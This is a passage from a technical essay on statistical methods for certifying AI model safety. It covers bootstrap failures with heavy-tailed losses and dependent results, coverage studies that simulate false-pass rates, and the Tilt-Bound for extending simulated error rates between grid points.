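The simplest fix is to bootstrap the estimate without the cut-off and apply the cut-off only when reporting it. This isn't always possible, because some estimators have the constraint built in. Horowitz cites Andrews (2000) for several other resampling methods that are consistent at the boundary. One is to draw smaller resamples, which has a drawback described below.

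### Averages that depend on rare losses

A severity-weighted score may have infinite variance. The bootstrap of its average is then inconsistent, a result Taddy and colleagues credit to Athreya (1987). With tails this heavy, a single observation can account for much of the variation in the average. In a large sample, that observation is missing from about 37% of resamples, appears once in another 37%, and appears at least twice in the remaining 26%. The resampled averages then depend mostly on how often it was drawn.

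The sample also tends to lack the losses that matter most. Suppose an agent's loss on a task exceeds x dollars with probability x^(−1.5), for x of at least 1. The average loss is then $3, and the variance is infinite. In half of all samples of 300 tasks, no loss exceeds about $57, although losses above that amount make up 13% of the true average. For this distribution, halving the typical error of the sample average takes eight times as many tasks, instead of the four times as many needed when the variance is finite.

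Taddy and colleagues repair the bootstrap by using the observed data below a high threshold and fitting a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for values beyond a threshold, to the data above it. They prove that this bootstrap is consistent if the threshold rises with the sample size. Their estimates improved considerably when they took information about the tail from a larger set of eBay data, including 100,000 users who had spent more than $2,000. Safety testers seldom have a comparable record of large losses. The method also assumes a particular tail shape, which testers can hardly check with a few hundred tests.

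Bahadur and Savage showed that no test of an average loss, with or without resampling, can be useful unless we assume some limit on how large losses can be.

Take a safe agent whose average loss A is below the limit L. Now imagine a second agent that behaves identically, except that on each task it has a small probability ε of losing a large amount M instead. Choose

M = (L − (1 − ε)A) / ε,

so that the second agent's average loss is exactly L, which makes it unsafe. Over n tasks it has no large loss with probability (1 − ε)^n, and in that case its results look just like those of the safe agent. Therefore

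P(pass | unsafe agent) ≥ (1 − ε)^n × P(pass | safe agent).

If the test's false-pass rate is at most 5%, the safe agent's chance of passing is at most 0.05/(1 − ε)^n. This bound holds for every ε, however small, so the safe agent passes at most 5% of the time, as does an agent that never loses anything. A tester who ignored the data and passed 5% of agents at random would do equally well.

Capping the loss from a single task solves the problem because M can no longer grow without limit. Suppose the limit on the average loss is $10 and the agent's account permissions prevent it from losing more than $10,000 on a task. If the tester passes only agents with no losses, the unsafe agent that is hardest to catch loses $10,000 once in 1,000 tasks, and a test of 2,995 tasks is enough to keep the false-pass rate to 5%. With a cap of $1 million, the test needs about 300,000 tasks. To pass agents with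 some losses, the tester needs a bound that is valid for any scores in a fixed range. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) combines such a bound with a Clopper–Pearson bound to judge whether changes to an AI agent really improve it.

The cap has to be a real limit on the loss the agent can cause. If a tester instead imposes one by recording every loss above $10,000 as $10,000, the certificate covers only the first $10,000 of each loss. Taddy and colleagues note that estimates made this way are very sensitive to where the analyst sets the cap.

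### Resampling the wrong unit

If four models each attempt the same three tasks, the twelve results are not independent, because if one model fails a task, the others are likely to fail it too. *Amplify, Don't Create* (Corll, 2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, warns against counting several models' runs on the same tasks as independent evidence. Its main result rested on only three or four independent tasks, too few for a well-powered test.

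The design effect is the factor by which dependence inflates the variance. With four results per task, it is 1 + 3ρ, where ρ is the correlation between results on the same task. The last column below shows the false-pass rate in a large test of this kind if the tester resamples individual results at a nominal level of 5%, assuming the average is approximately normal.

| Correlation within a task | Variance inflation | Independent results that 12 are worth | Boundary case passes |
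|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 12 | 5.0% |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 7.5 | 9.7% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 14.9% |
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 18.6% |
| 1 | 4.0 | 3 | 20.5% |

Besides shared tasks, similarity in meaning between prompts can also make test results dependent. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) converted the prompts of several popular benchmarks into numerical representations of their meaning and measured how tightly they cluster using the Hopkins statistic, which is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and approaches 1 for strong clusters. It was above 0.6 for every benchmark or benchmark category in the study. Prompts with similar meanings don't necessarily fail together, so the statistic shows where to look for correlated failures but doesn't measure how strong the correlation is.

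The usual fix is a cluster bootstrap that resamples whole tasks. *TAF-MED* (2026) tests whether models keep refusing unsafe medical requests over a three-turn conversation. It resamples scenarios, keeping all three turns and every model's responses together for each scenario. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) resamples tasks for its main comparisons but individual matched runs for some secondary ones, so readers can't directly compare the widths of the two sets of intervals.

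The right unit to resample depends on what the certificate covers. If it covers only the tasks in the test, those tasks are fixed and the uncertainty comes from variation between repeated runs. If it covers other tasks of the same kind, the tester must resample tasks. A claim about models that weren't in the test must also account for differences between models, and four models provide little information about those.

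Resampling tasks works poorly when there are only a few. With three tasks, a resample has a 1/27 (3.7%) chance of containing only the worst task. This is less than 5%, so the 95th percentile is the next-highest average, in which the worst task appears twice and the middle one once. If the task scores are normally distributed, a boundary case passes 19.3% of the time. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises against using the cluster bootstrap as the default remedy for small numbers of clusters, and says that no single minimum number is safe in all situations.

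*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) uses a simpler method. It averages the results within each task and builds an interval from these averages using Student's t distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of tasks. For three tasks, the one-sided 95% multiplier is 2.92, compared with 1.645 for the normal distribution. If the task averages are independent and normal, the false-pass rate is exactly 5%. However, the interval is wide, so the test will reject many safe models. The method also fails if all tasks have the same average, because the estimated standard error is zero.

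### Smaller resamples and smoothing

For maxima and for parameters on a boundary, statisticians often recommend drawing fewer observations than the sample contains. The *m-out-of-n bootstrap* draws m of the n observations with replacement, and *subsampling* draws them without replacement. Horowitz explains that subsampling works under weak conditions because a subsample is a smaller random sample from the real population, whereas an ordinary bootstrap resample is drawn from the observed data. The tester measures how much the score varies between subsamples and rescales this to the full sample size. In theory, m must grow with n while m/n approaches zero.

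Drawing resamples smaller than the original sample fixes the bootstrap's problem with the maximum. If a tester draws 100 of 10,000 outputs, the resample contains the worst output only 1% of the time, compared with 63% for a full-sized resample. But to rescale the error to the full sample size, the tester must know how quickly it shrinks as the sample grows. For evenly spread scores, the gap between the sample maximum and the highest possible score shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the sample size. If scores become sparse near the upper end, the gap shrinks more slowly, and the same rescaling gives a bound that is too low.

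The method also loses precision where the ordinary bootstrap is valid. According to Horowitz, the error in the estimated distribution is of order n^(−1/3) for subsampling, but at most of order n^(−1/2) for the ordinary bootstrap in most applications. At these rates, reducing the error tenfold takes 1,000 times as much data with subsampling and 100 times as much with the ordinary bootstrap. Litvinova and Silvapulle add that smaller resamples don't appear to perform well in finite samples for estimates of rare events.

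No method of choosing m is reliable in general. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) uses the m-out-of-n bootstrap to correct AI leaderboards, where the top score is usually too high because the winner was partly lucky. For a coding benchmark with 500 tasks, it sets m to 500^0.9, or 268, more than half the sample. In a simulation based on that benchmark, the correction reduced the winner's average overstatement from 1.41 percentage points to 0.21. The same kind of luck makes a model version look too safe if a developer picks it for having the fewest failures. But Xu and colleagues know of no universal rule for choosing m that comes with a guarantee, and their proof assumes groups of exactly tied models with clear gaps between the groups. *CLT and Edgeworth Expansion for m-out-of-n Bootstrap Estimators* (Banerjee and Chakrabarty, 2025) shows that for medians, the error shrinks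 more slowly if m is too small.

The most serious drawback for certification is that smaller resamples can be valid for each model separately but not for all models at once. Horowitz cites Andrews and Guggenberger's proof of this for subsampling. In the uplift example, suppose the limit is three standard errors above zero and the tester uses the basic method with resamples a tenth the size of the data. The standard error in these resamples is about three times as large, so an uplift well above zero looks close to zero. The smaller resamples, meant as a repair, raise a boundary model's chance of passing from 6.7% with full-sized resamples to 24%.

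Smoothing the data before resampling can also restore consistency. Sen, Banerjee and Woodroofe (2010), in *Inconsistency of Bootstrap*, studied the Grenander estimator, which estimates how frequent each value is by fitting a curve that never rises as the values increase. A tester might use it if more severe harms are always rarer. They found that the bootstrap distribution doesn't converge as the sample grows, whether one resamples the data or draws from the fitted curve, although one step of their argument relies on simulation. Drawing from a smoothed version of the curve works, as does the m-out-of-n bootstrap. To use the smoothed version, the tester has to decide how much to smooth, and the true curve must itself be smooth near the point of interest.

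Neither kind of subsample helps when a model has had no failures, because every subsample will also contain none. Smoothing can produce a bound above zero in that case, but the size of the bound depends on the artificial failures that the tester adds.

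## How to measure a false-pass rate by simulation

Tests that weight failures by severity, resample groups of prompts or combine several benchmarks seldom have an exact formula for the false-pass rate. A tester can still measure how often such a test passes an unsafe model by simulating the model's results thousands of times, running the test on each set of results, and counting the passes. Statisticians call this a coverage study when it checks a confidence interval or bound.

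### The steps of a coverage study

1. Choose the null scenarios. Each one describes an unsafe model, the number of trials, and how strongly the results depend on each other.
2. Generate one set of test results from a scenario. The designer sets the true failure rate, so there is no doubt that the model is unsafe.
3. Run the whole test on these results and record whether the model passes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times with new random numbers. The share of runs that pass is the estimated false-pass rate in that scenario.

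Before generating any data, the designer has to fix every detail of the test that could change a verdict. For a bootstrap test, these details include the number of resamples and whether a bound equal to the limit counts as a pass. A designer who changes the number of resamples to save computing time measures a different test, and in the earlier example with 100 trials, such a change doubled the false-pass rate. If the designer adjusts the pass mark after seeing the simulated results, the adjusted test needs newly simulated data.

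The computer usually draws the failures directly, without running an AI model. The study becomes expensive when an AI system makes part of the decision. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, checked an AI agent that decides whether a generic drug is equivalent to the original. The null hypothesis is that the drugs are not equivalent, so a wrong approval corresponds to a false pass. A full session with the agent cost about $1.50, so 500,000 simulated studies of one scenario would cost about $750,000. The researchers instead simulated the agent's fixed decision rule, and separately checked that the full agent reached the same decision as the rule in 14 cases, most of them close calls.

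Mistakes in generating the data can make a test look better than it is. In *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, Morris, White and Crowther (2017) warn against adjusting each simulated data set to match the intended value exactly. Suppose a designer simulates a true failure rate of 5% by putting exactly 15 failures into every set of 300 trials. A test that allows at most 9 failures would never pass this model, so the estimated false-pass rate would be zero. Each trial has to have a 5% probability of failure instead, so that the number of failures varies and some sets have 9 or fewer by chance.

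Resampling real test results has a similar problem. If a real model failed 9 of 300 trials, drawing from its results simulates a model with a true failure rate of 3%, which is safe under a 5% limit. The designer must first raise the rate to 5%, for example by drawing the failed answers more often.

The measured false-pass rate also depends on how the simulation treats runs in which the software returns no answer. The studentized bootstrap, for example, can't compute a bound when a sample has no failures. With a 1% limit and 200 trials, a model whose true failure rate is exactly 1% produces such a sample in 13.4% of runs. If the tester would certify a model with no observed failures, these runs are false passes, and leaving them out makes the false-pass rate look too low. Morris and colleagues suggest simulating what an analyst would do next when a method fails.

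They also recommend including a method with known properties. A Clopper–Pearson test with 300 independent trials and a 5% limit should pass the boundary model in 3.4% of runs. If the simulation gives a clearly different figure, the code contains an error. This can happen when statistical software resets its random number generator each time it is called, which makes the runs nearly identical.

### Missing the true rate and passing an unsafe model

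Coverage studies usually report how often a bound misses the true value, while a regulator wants to know how often an unsafe model passes. For a one-sided bound, the two figures are equal at the limit. Write U for the upper bound, L for the limit and p for the true failure rate. The model passes if U < L. For the boundary model p = L, so it passes exactly when U < p, which means that the bound has missed the true rate. Therefore

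P(pass | p = L) = P(U < p | p = L) = 1 − coverage at the limit.

If a one-sided bound has 93.5% coverage at the limit, the false-pass rate there is 6.5%.

The false-pass rate and the miss rate differ when p is not at the limit L. When p is above L, every pass is still a miss, but a bound between L and p misses the true rate without passing the model. The false-pass rate is then at most the miss rate. When p is below L, the model is safe, so a miss does no harm. Good average coverage across many failure rates is therefore a poor guide to the false-pass rate. With discrete data, U can equal L. If the rule counts this as a pass, the designer should count passes instead of misses.

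Two-sided coverage is even less informative, because errors at the two ends can offset each other. For example, with 300 trials and a boundary model at 5%, the percentile bootstrap's two-sided 90% interval covers the true rate 90.6% of the time, close to the nominal 90%. The interval lies below the true rate 6.5% of the time and above it 2.9% of the time. Its upper end is the one-sided 95% bound, so the false-pass rate is 6.5% instead of the intended 5%.

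In clinical trials simulated by Morris and colleagues, one method assumed that the risk of death stays constant over time, when in fact it rose. Its estimates of the treatment effect were biased and its standard errors were too large. These two errors offset each other, so the nominal 95% intervals covered the true effect 96.0% of the time, but most of the intervals that missed lay on the same side of it. A safety test with such a bias could have correct two-sided coverage and still pass too many unsafe models.

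### Planning the study

Morris and colleagues propose planning a simulation under five headings, abbreviated as ADEMP: aims, data-generating mechanisms, estimands (the quantities that a method tries to estimate), methods and performance measures. For a test with a 5% limit and 300 prompts, ten from each of 30 templates, the plan could look like this.

| Heading | Plan for the example |
|---|---|
| Aims | Find out whether the false-pass rate stays at or below 5% when prompts from one template tend to fail together |
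| Data-generating mechanisms | Give each template its own failure probability, with an average of 5% over all possible templates, and draw ten results from it; vary the number of templates and the correlation within them |
| Estimands | The failure rate over all prompts that such templates could produce |
| Methods | The cluster bootstrap, with Clopper–Pearson as a control |
| Performance measures | The share of runs that pass in each unsafe scenario, with its Monte Carlo error; the share of safe models that the test refuses |

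The estimand deserves the most thought in this example. If the certificate covers only the 30 templates in the test, the true rate is the average failure probability of those templates, and a simulation that draws new templates for every run estimates a different quantity. Morris and colleagues reviewed 100 simulation studies from the 2015 volume of *Statistics in Medicine*. Of the 64 that evaluated an estimate of some quantity, 13 did not specify the quantity.

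They also advise varying the factors together, because having few templates and having strong correlation within templates may each be tolerable alone but are much worse in combination. Four levels of correlation and three numbers of templates make twelve scenarios, and changing one factor at a time from a standard case would cover only six.

### The number of runs

A simulated false-pass rate is itself an estimate. Suppose a model has probability q of passing in any one run. Each run then adds one or zero to the count of passes, with variance q(1 − q). Over N independent runs the variance of the count is Nq(1 − q). Dividing the count by N divides its variance by N², so the Monte Carlo standard error of the estimated rate is

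√( q(1 − q) / N ).

Solving for N gives the number of runs needed for a chosen precision. Morris and colleagues calculate that estimating 95% coverage with a standard error of half a percentage point takes 95 × 5 / 0.5² = 1,900 runs. Estimating a 5% false-pass rate takes the same number, because q(1 − q) is the same for 5% and 95%. A designer with no idea what the rate will be can safely assume 50%, which requires 10,000 runs.

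With 1,900 runs, the estimate for a test whose true rate is 5% will usually fall between 4% and 6%. That is precise enough to detect the problem with the percentile bootstrap in the 300-trial example, whose rate of 6.5% is three standard errors above the nominal level, but not to distinguish a rate of 5.0% from one of 5.5%. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 percentage points requires 47,500 runs.

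Many published studies are less precise than this. The most common numbers of runs in the journal review were 500 and 1,000, which give standard errors of 1.0 and 0.7 points for a rate of 5%. Only 4 of the 87 studies that reported the number of runs gave any reason for it, and 93 of the 100 did not mention Monte Carlo standard errors. Kenny and Wolock (2024) describe 1,000 or 10,000 runs per scenario as typical. Their software package, *SimEngine*, calculates the Monte Carlo error automatically.

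Morris and colleagues point out that simulations are easy to extend if the error turns out too large. A designer can safely add runs to reach a precision set in advance. But adding runs because the result just missed the target gives the test a second chance, like the tester who extends a run of 299 trials after seeing a failure. Sun and colleagues fix the number of runs before each simulation for this reason.

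### Reporting the worst scenario

A test's size depends on the worst case, so a report should give the result for the worst scenario, which an average can hide. In the 300-trial example, the percentile bootstrap passes a model with a true failure rate of 5% in 6.5% of runs, one with a rate of 6% in 1.3%, and one with a rate of 7% in 0.2%. These pass rates average 2.7%, which makes the test look cautious, although its size is above the nominal 5%. Morris and colleagues also recommend against averaging over different true values.

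A test's false-pass rate may exceed the claimed rate only in a narrow range of scenarios. Sun and colleagues simulated a rule that the US Food and Drug Administration uses for generic drugs whose effects vary a lot within the same patient. The rule widens the limits for equivalence when the variability observed in a study exceeds a fixed value. With 48 subjects, the rate of wrong approvals, nominally 5%, reached 12.0% for drugs whose true variability was just below that value and fell below 5% for drugs just above it.

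Looking for the worst scenario introduces a bias of its own, because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be one that chance pushed up. Suppose the true rate is exactly 5% in each of 252 scenarios and the designer simulates them independently. The highest estimate would then be about as follows.

| Runs per scenario | Standard error of each estimate | Expected highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
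| 1,000 | 0.69 points | 7.0% |
| 1,900 | 0.50 points | 6.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.22 points | 5.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.07 points | 5.2% |

With 1,900 runs, a test that meets its claim in every scenario would still appear to have a false-pass rate of 6.5% in at least one. The designer can correct this by simulating the apparent worst scenario again with new random numbers. The second estimate is unbiased for that scenario, but it may still understate the test's size, since noise in the first round could have hidden a worse scenario.

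The upward bias does no harm if the designer only wants to show that no false-pass rate exceeds a target. The designer calculates an upper confidence bound on the rate for each scenario and accepts the test only if every bound is at or below the target. Sun and colleagues prove that ordinary 95% bounds are enough for this, however many scenarios there are. An invalid test has a rate above the target in at least one scenario, and the designer would accept it only if the bound for that scenario came out too low, which happens at most 5% of the time. Adding scenarios can only make acceptance harder.

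### Why a test exactly at its level cannot be validated

A simulation that checks a test has the same structure as the test. Each simulated certification is a trial, each false pass is a failure, and the claimed rate is the limit on the failure rate. The Clopper–Pearson formula therefore gives an exact upper bound on the false-pass rate from the number of false passes and the number of runs.

So simulation also can't confirm that a false-pass rate equals its target. If the true rate is exactly 5%, a 95% upper bound will be above 5% in at least 95% of simulations, however many runs each one uses. More runs only bring the bound closer to 5%. The simulation will therefore nearly always fail to validate a test at exactly its nominal level, even though the test is valid.

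To pass such a check, a test needs a true false-pass rate below the target, and the number of runs needed roughly quadruples each time the gap halves. Sun and colleagues calculated how many runs give a 90% chance of passing when the target is 4.52% and the bounds have 99.88% confidence. A test whose rate is 0.52 percentage points below the target needs 28,008 runs per scenario. One 0.2 points below needs 197,187, and one 0.1 points below needs 796,052.

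One paper uses the term "validity reserve" for how far below the claimed error rate a test's nominal level must be set for the test to pass. It measures the reserve for the standard test of whether two drugs are equivalent, using 252 simulated null scenarios, all on the boundary of equivalence, with 100,000 runs each. The scenarios differed in the variability of the drug's effect, the number of subjects, the balance between groups and the share of subjects who dropped out. At a nominal level of 5%, the highest estimated error rate was 5.159% and the highest upper bound was 5.411%, so the test failed. At a nominal level of 4.52%, the highest upper bound was 4.933%, so the test passed.

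The failure at 5% is not evidence that the test is faulty. Sun and colleagues prove that the test's error rate never exceeds the nominal level for normally distributed data, and the table above shows that noise alone could produce a highest estimate of about 5.2%. Their bounds were also stricter than necessary because they had to hold in all 252 scenarios at once. An ordinary 95% bound for the worst scenario would have been about 5.27%, which still fails.

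Running more simulations shrinks the reserve, which fell from 0.66 points with 50,000 runs per scenario to 0.16 points with a million. Running the test at the lower level reduced the chance of approving a truly equivalent drug by 1.27 points on average and by 2.88 points at most. In a safety certification, this loss would mean more false alarms.

Tests that count failures often have a false-pass rate below the claimed one, because their pass mark is a whole number. In 1,900 runs, the Clopper–Pearson test with 300 trials and a 5% limit on the failure rate would typically pass the boundary model about 65 times, which gives an upper bound of 4.2% and validates the claimed false-pass rate of 5%. But with a 1% limit, the rule that allows no failures in 299 trials has a false-pass rate of 4.95%, which a calculator gives directly as 0.99^299. Confirming by simulation that this rate is below 5% would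 take about 1.9 million runs for a 90% chance of success.

### Choosing the scenarios fairly

A designer can make a test look good without falsifying anything, for example by simulating only models whose true failure rates are far above the limit. In the 300-trial example, the percentile bootstrap passes a model with a true failure rate of 7% only 0.2% of the time. A report that simulated only such models could truthfully say that the false-pass rate was far below 5% in every scenario.

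A simulation can also miss an inflated error rate if it uses only well-behaved data, such as normally distributed data. Sun and colleagues ran the drug equivalence test at a nominal level of 4%, which their proof guarantees for normally distributed data. When they resampled subjects from a real study to simulate studies of 24 subjects each, the error rate was about 5.2%.

Morris and colleagues also mention running a simulation under many random seeds and reporting the most favourable result. If the true false-pass rate is 6% and each simulation has 1,000 runs, the lowest estimate from ten seeds will average about 4.9%. They prefer to explain the contradictory results in the literature more charitably, by suggesting that researchers develop methods for the problems they know and then simulate those problems.

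Preregistration prevents some of this. The designer publishes the scenarios, the number of runs and the rules for judging the results before the main simulation starts. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, preregistered a comparison of three pretrained AI models with a standard regression method. The programs would not start the main simulation until someone had recorded the registration's link and time. A pilot run had shaped some of the design, but it used separate random numbers, and none of its data entered the results.

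A preregistered set of scenarios can still be unrepresentative. Ebrahim's study had 48 core scenarios, all with eight predictors, and 1,000 designs with randomly drawn settings. A statistical model fitted to the random designs predicted what each core scenario should show. The registered rule required agreement in at least 40 of the 48, but only 12 to 15 agreed, depending on the AI model. Part of the mismatch may come from the fitted model, since a more flexible version tried afterwards raised agreement to between 26 and 29. These comparisons concern the accuracy of risk predictions, not false-pass rates, but a coverage study depends on its scenarios in the same way. It can also miss an unsafe case that lies between the simulated ones.

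Preregistration is also hard to enforce for simulations. A clinical trial needs approval before it can collect data, whereas a designer can run a simulation privately, see which scenarios are favourable, and write the protocol afterwards. Morris and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that designers must also justify their choices in the protocol. A designer who leaves out models at the limit would have to explain why.

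Taking the choice of scenarios away from the designer helps more. In Sun and colleagues' procedure, whoever proposes a new version of an AI system has no say in which scenarios the validator uses. Morris and colleagues suggest that researchers whose simulations give conflicting results should design the next one together. They also suggest that all designers should publish their code, so that a critic can add a missing scenario and run it.

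## Covering the unsafe cases between the simulated ones

Simulations can cover only finitely many unsafe models, but a claimed false-pass rate applies to all of them. If the test's rule counts failures, simulating one model whose failure rate is exactly at the limit is enough, because no unsafe model is more likely to pass. Other tests don't have this shortcut. For example, if a test measures failure rates in four categories of harm and pools information between them, nobody knows in advance which unsafe combination of the four rates is most likely to pass. Simulating every combination of 20 values per rate takes 160,000 scenarios and still leaves gaps between them.

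### How medical regulators treat simulated error rates

Drug regulators met this problem in adaptive trials, which change in response to interim results and often have no exact formula for the error rate. The equivalent of a false pass is concluding that a useless treatment works. *Guarantees for Comprehensive Simulation Assessment of Statistical Methods* (Yang, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) traces how the regulators' attitude changed. At a 2009 forum co-hosted by the US Food and Drug Administration, a panel repeated the view that simulation cannot prove control of the error rate. As late as 2018, European regulators wanted a special reason for using any design whose error rate only simulation could establish, particularly if a design with a mathematical proof was available.

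The FDA's 2019 guidance was more open, allowing a company to simulate a grid of plausible values and argue from the "totality of the evidence" that the highest error rate probably stayed within the target. Yang and colleagues object that the amount of evidence required is a matter of interpretation. In three of five case studies from an FDA programme for complex designs, the regulators asked for more simulations or scenarios.

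*E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), an international draft guideline published by the FDA, is more specific. Under the draft, companies should justify why their grid covers all plausible scenarios and is fine enough, for example by showing that the error rate can only rise or only fall as an assumption changes. The draft suggests at least 100,000 runs per scenario to estimate the error rate. It also acknowledges that simulations can't cover every combination of nuisance parameters, the unknown quantities that affect the error rate but aren't being tested, so designs that depend on simulation need extra justification.

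Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reports that drug companies and European industry groups have objected to having to justify adaptive designs at all. E20 was not among the guidelines adopted as final at the June 2026 meeting (Swissmedic, *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*). The older regional guidance remains valid until E20 is final.

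### The Tilt-Bound

Yang and colleagues give a proof rather than a plausibility argument. Their method, Continuous Simulation Extension, runs simulations at a grid of points and then calculates how far the false-pass rate could rise between them. The rate can't jump, because models with almost the same failure rates produce almost the same data, and the verdict depends only on the data.

The inequality behind the method is called the *Tilt-Bound*. Let θ₀ be a simulated unsafe case, θ a nearby one, and f(θ) the chance of passing at θ. For a data set x, let F(x) be 1 if the test passes the model and 0 otherwise, and let r(x) be the probability (or density) of x under θ divided by that under θ₀. Averaging over data from θ₀, written E₀, gives

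f(θ) = E₀[F × r].

Hölder's inequality limits the average of a product. For any q above 1, and s chosen so that 1/s + 1/q = 1,

E₀[F × r] ≤ (E₀[F^s])^(1/s) × (E₀[r^q])^(1/q).

Since F is always 0 or 1, F^s equals F, and the first factor is f(θ₀)^(1 − 1/q). Therefore

f(θ) ≤ f(θ₀)^(1 − 1/q) × (E₀[r^q])^(1/q).

The second factor depends on how the data are distributed but not on how the test works, so the test can be a bootstrap, a Bayesian model or a black box. Every q gives a valid bound, so the tester uses the q that gives the lowest one.

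For a normally distributed score, measure distances in standard errors and let θ lie v away from θ₀. Then r = exp(vZ − v²/2), where Z is a standard normal variable, and the average of r^q is exp(q(q − 1)v²/2). If the false-pass rate at the simulated point is a, the bound becomes

a^(1 − 1/q) × exp((q − 1)v²/2).

Setting the derivative of the bound's logarithm to zero gives the best q, which is √(2 ln(1/a))/v. For a rate of 2.0% and a distance of 0.1, q is about 28 and the bound is 2.6%. For a one-sided test, which compares the score with a fixed threshold, the exact rate at that distance is 2.5%. The next table shows how the bound loosens with distance for such a test when its exact error rate at the boundary is 2.5%.

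| Distance from simulated point to boundary, in standard errors | Error rate at the simulated point | Tilt-Bound at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| 0.25 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 0.15% | 3.4% |

Older inequalities are much looser. At a distance of 0.25, Pinsker's inequality, a standard limit on how much probabilities can differ between two distributions, gives 13.9%. Sklar's earlier bound, derived from a Taylor expansion, gives 5.3%.

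For n independent pass/fail trials, the same steps take a false-pass rate a at failure probability p₀ and give a bound at failure probability p:

a^(1 − 1/q) × [ p^q p₀^(1 − q) + (1 − p)^q (1 − p₀)^(1 − q) ]^(n/q).

In the 300-trial example, a model with a 6% failure rate passes the percentile bootstrap test 1.3% of the time. From that figure alone, the Tilt-Bound shows that a model with a 5% failure rate passes at most 7.7% of the time. The exact figure is 6.5%. If we start instead from a model with a 5.1% failure rate, which passes 5.6% of the time, the bound for the 5% model drops to 6.6%.

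### Validating a pass mark or calibrating a new one

The tester divides the region of unsafe cases into small boxes called tiles and simulates one point in each, usually the centre. The Tilt-Bound then has to hold everywhere in the tile. For many common models, including the normal and the binomial, checking the corners is enough, because for each q the bound is highest at one of them. With pass/fail trials, this requires measuring the tile in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of failure rates.

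*Validation* checks a test whose pass mark is already fixed. In each tile, the tester calculates a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the simulated false-pass rate, to allow for Monte Carlo error, and uses it as *a* in the Tilt-Bound. With 2,000 false passes in 100,000 runs, the upper bound is about 2.1%. Using this instead of 2% raises the Tilt-Bound from 2.6% to 2.7% at a distance of 0.1 standard errors from the simulated point. The tester accepts the claimed rate if no tile's result exceeds it. As in Sun and colleagues' procedure, ordinary 95% bounds are enough, however many tiles there are.

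*Calibration* sets the pass mark. Suppose a model passes when its score is below a threshold, the nominal level is 5%, and the edge of a tile lies 0.1 standard errors from its centre. Solving the Tilt-Bound backwards gives a maximum false-pass rate of 3.9% at the centre. The tester simulates 9,999 scores there, sorts them, and sets the threshold at the 389th smallest. A new score from the same model is equally likely to take any of the 10,000 possible ranks, so it falls below the threshold at most 3.89% of the time. The tester repeats this for every tile and keeps the strictest threshold.

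Validation can reject the test, and it has up to a 5% chance of accepting a false claim. Calibration always produces a pass mark, and the false-pass rate is at most 5% when averaged over the possible sets of simulations used to set it, so a particular pass mark may be slightly too lenient. Running too few simulations makes calibration stricter on average, which causes more false alarms and gives the developer a reason to run more simulations.

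### Two clinical trials with four unknown rates

Yang and colleagues validated a trial of one treatment in four groups of 35 patients, modelled on a published design. The analysis pools information between groups, so good results in one raise the estimates for the others. The original designers had tuned the test for a low error rate when the treatment doesn't work in any group. The bound on the error rate was low there but rose to 60% for some other combinations. It peaked where the treatment works well in one or two groups and the rest lie on the boundary, because the successful groups pull the others over the threshold. A safety test that pools categories of harm could fail in the same way, with three very safe categories causing a fourth at the limit to pass when it shouldn't.

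In their second example, which an FDA official suggested, Yang and colleagues calibrate a trial with three treatments and a control. At each of three interim analyses, the trial can drop treatments, stop, or send one treatment to a second stage, which has its own interim and final analyses. The four unknown success rates could each lie anywhere from 27% to 73%. Covering this region with the smallest tiles would have taken 281 trillion tiles. Yang and colleagues used 38.6 million. They used small tiles with up to 524,288 simulations each where the error rate was high, and large tiles with as few as 2,048 each where it was low. The 960 billion simulations took five days on one graphics processor.

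The calibrated trial guarantees an error rate of at most 2.5%, and its true rate is probably about 2.3%. Uncertainty from the finite number of simulations accounts for about 0.16 percentage points of the difference, and extending the results to the edges of the tiles accounts for 0.06. In the worst case, the control and two treatments succeeded about 62% of the time, and the third treatment succeeded 27% of the time, which is the edge of the region. The more obvious candidate was the case in which all treatments work exactly as well as the control.

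### The assumed region and family

The location of that worst case matters because the guarantee applies only within the region. If the third treatment's success rate can fall below 27%, the error rate rises above 2.5% and levels off at about 3.1%. Likewise, a safety test calibrated for failure rates up to 20% in every category would have no guaranteed error rate for a model that fails 60% of the time in one category.

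A wider region takes more computation. Another option, from Berger and Boos (1994), is to use the test's own data to rule out implausible values. A tester might construct a 99.9% confidence region for the unknown rates, keep the false-pass rate at or below 4.9% everywhere inside it, and add 0.1 percentage points for the chance that the region misses the true rates.

The guarantee also assumes a family of distributions for the data. If that family contains only independent pass/fail trials, the guarantee does not hold when prompts from one template fail together, even if the proof is correct. The tester can enlarge the family, for example by letting each template draw its own failure probability from a beta distribution with two unknown parameters. Yang and colleagues allow hidden quantities such as these per-template probabilities, provided the test doesn't use them. They acknowledge that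 choosing the family remains a subjective decision for regulators, and adding tiles can't correct a simulator that misdescribes real test results.

Within the assumed family, the guarantee holds even if the test's code contains an approximation or an undiscovered error, because the simulation runs that actual code.

### Estimates in place of unknown values

The number of tiles grows rapidly with the number of unknown quantities, and four unknowns already took up to trillions of simulations. Statisticians can reduce the computation by estimating the nuisance parameters from the data and simulating only at those estimates, which they call plugging in. But the false-pass rate can then be wrong even in large samples.

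Cho, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, demonstrate this with an experiment on two equally good options. The experiment collects 500 observations of each option, then gives the remaining 4,000 to the one with the higher average. The researchers tested a claim about the first option's mean by simulating the experiment under that claim, with the second option's mean as the nuisance parameter. When they ran the simulations with the second option's mean set to its estimate, the actual error rate was up to 12 percentage points above the nominal level.

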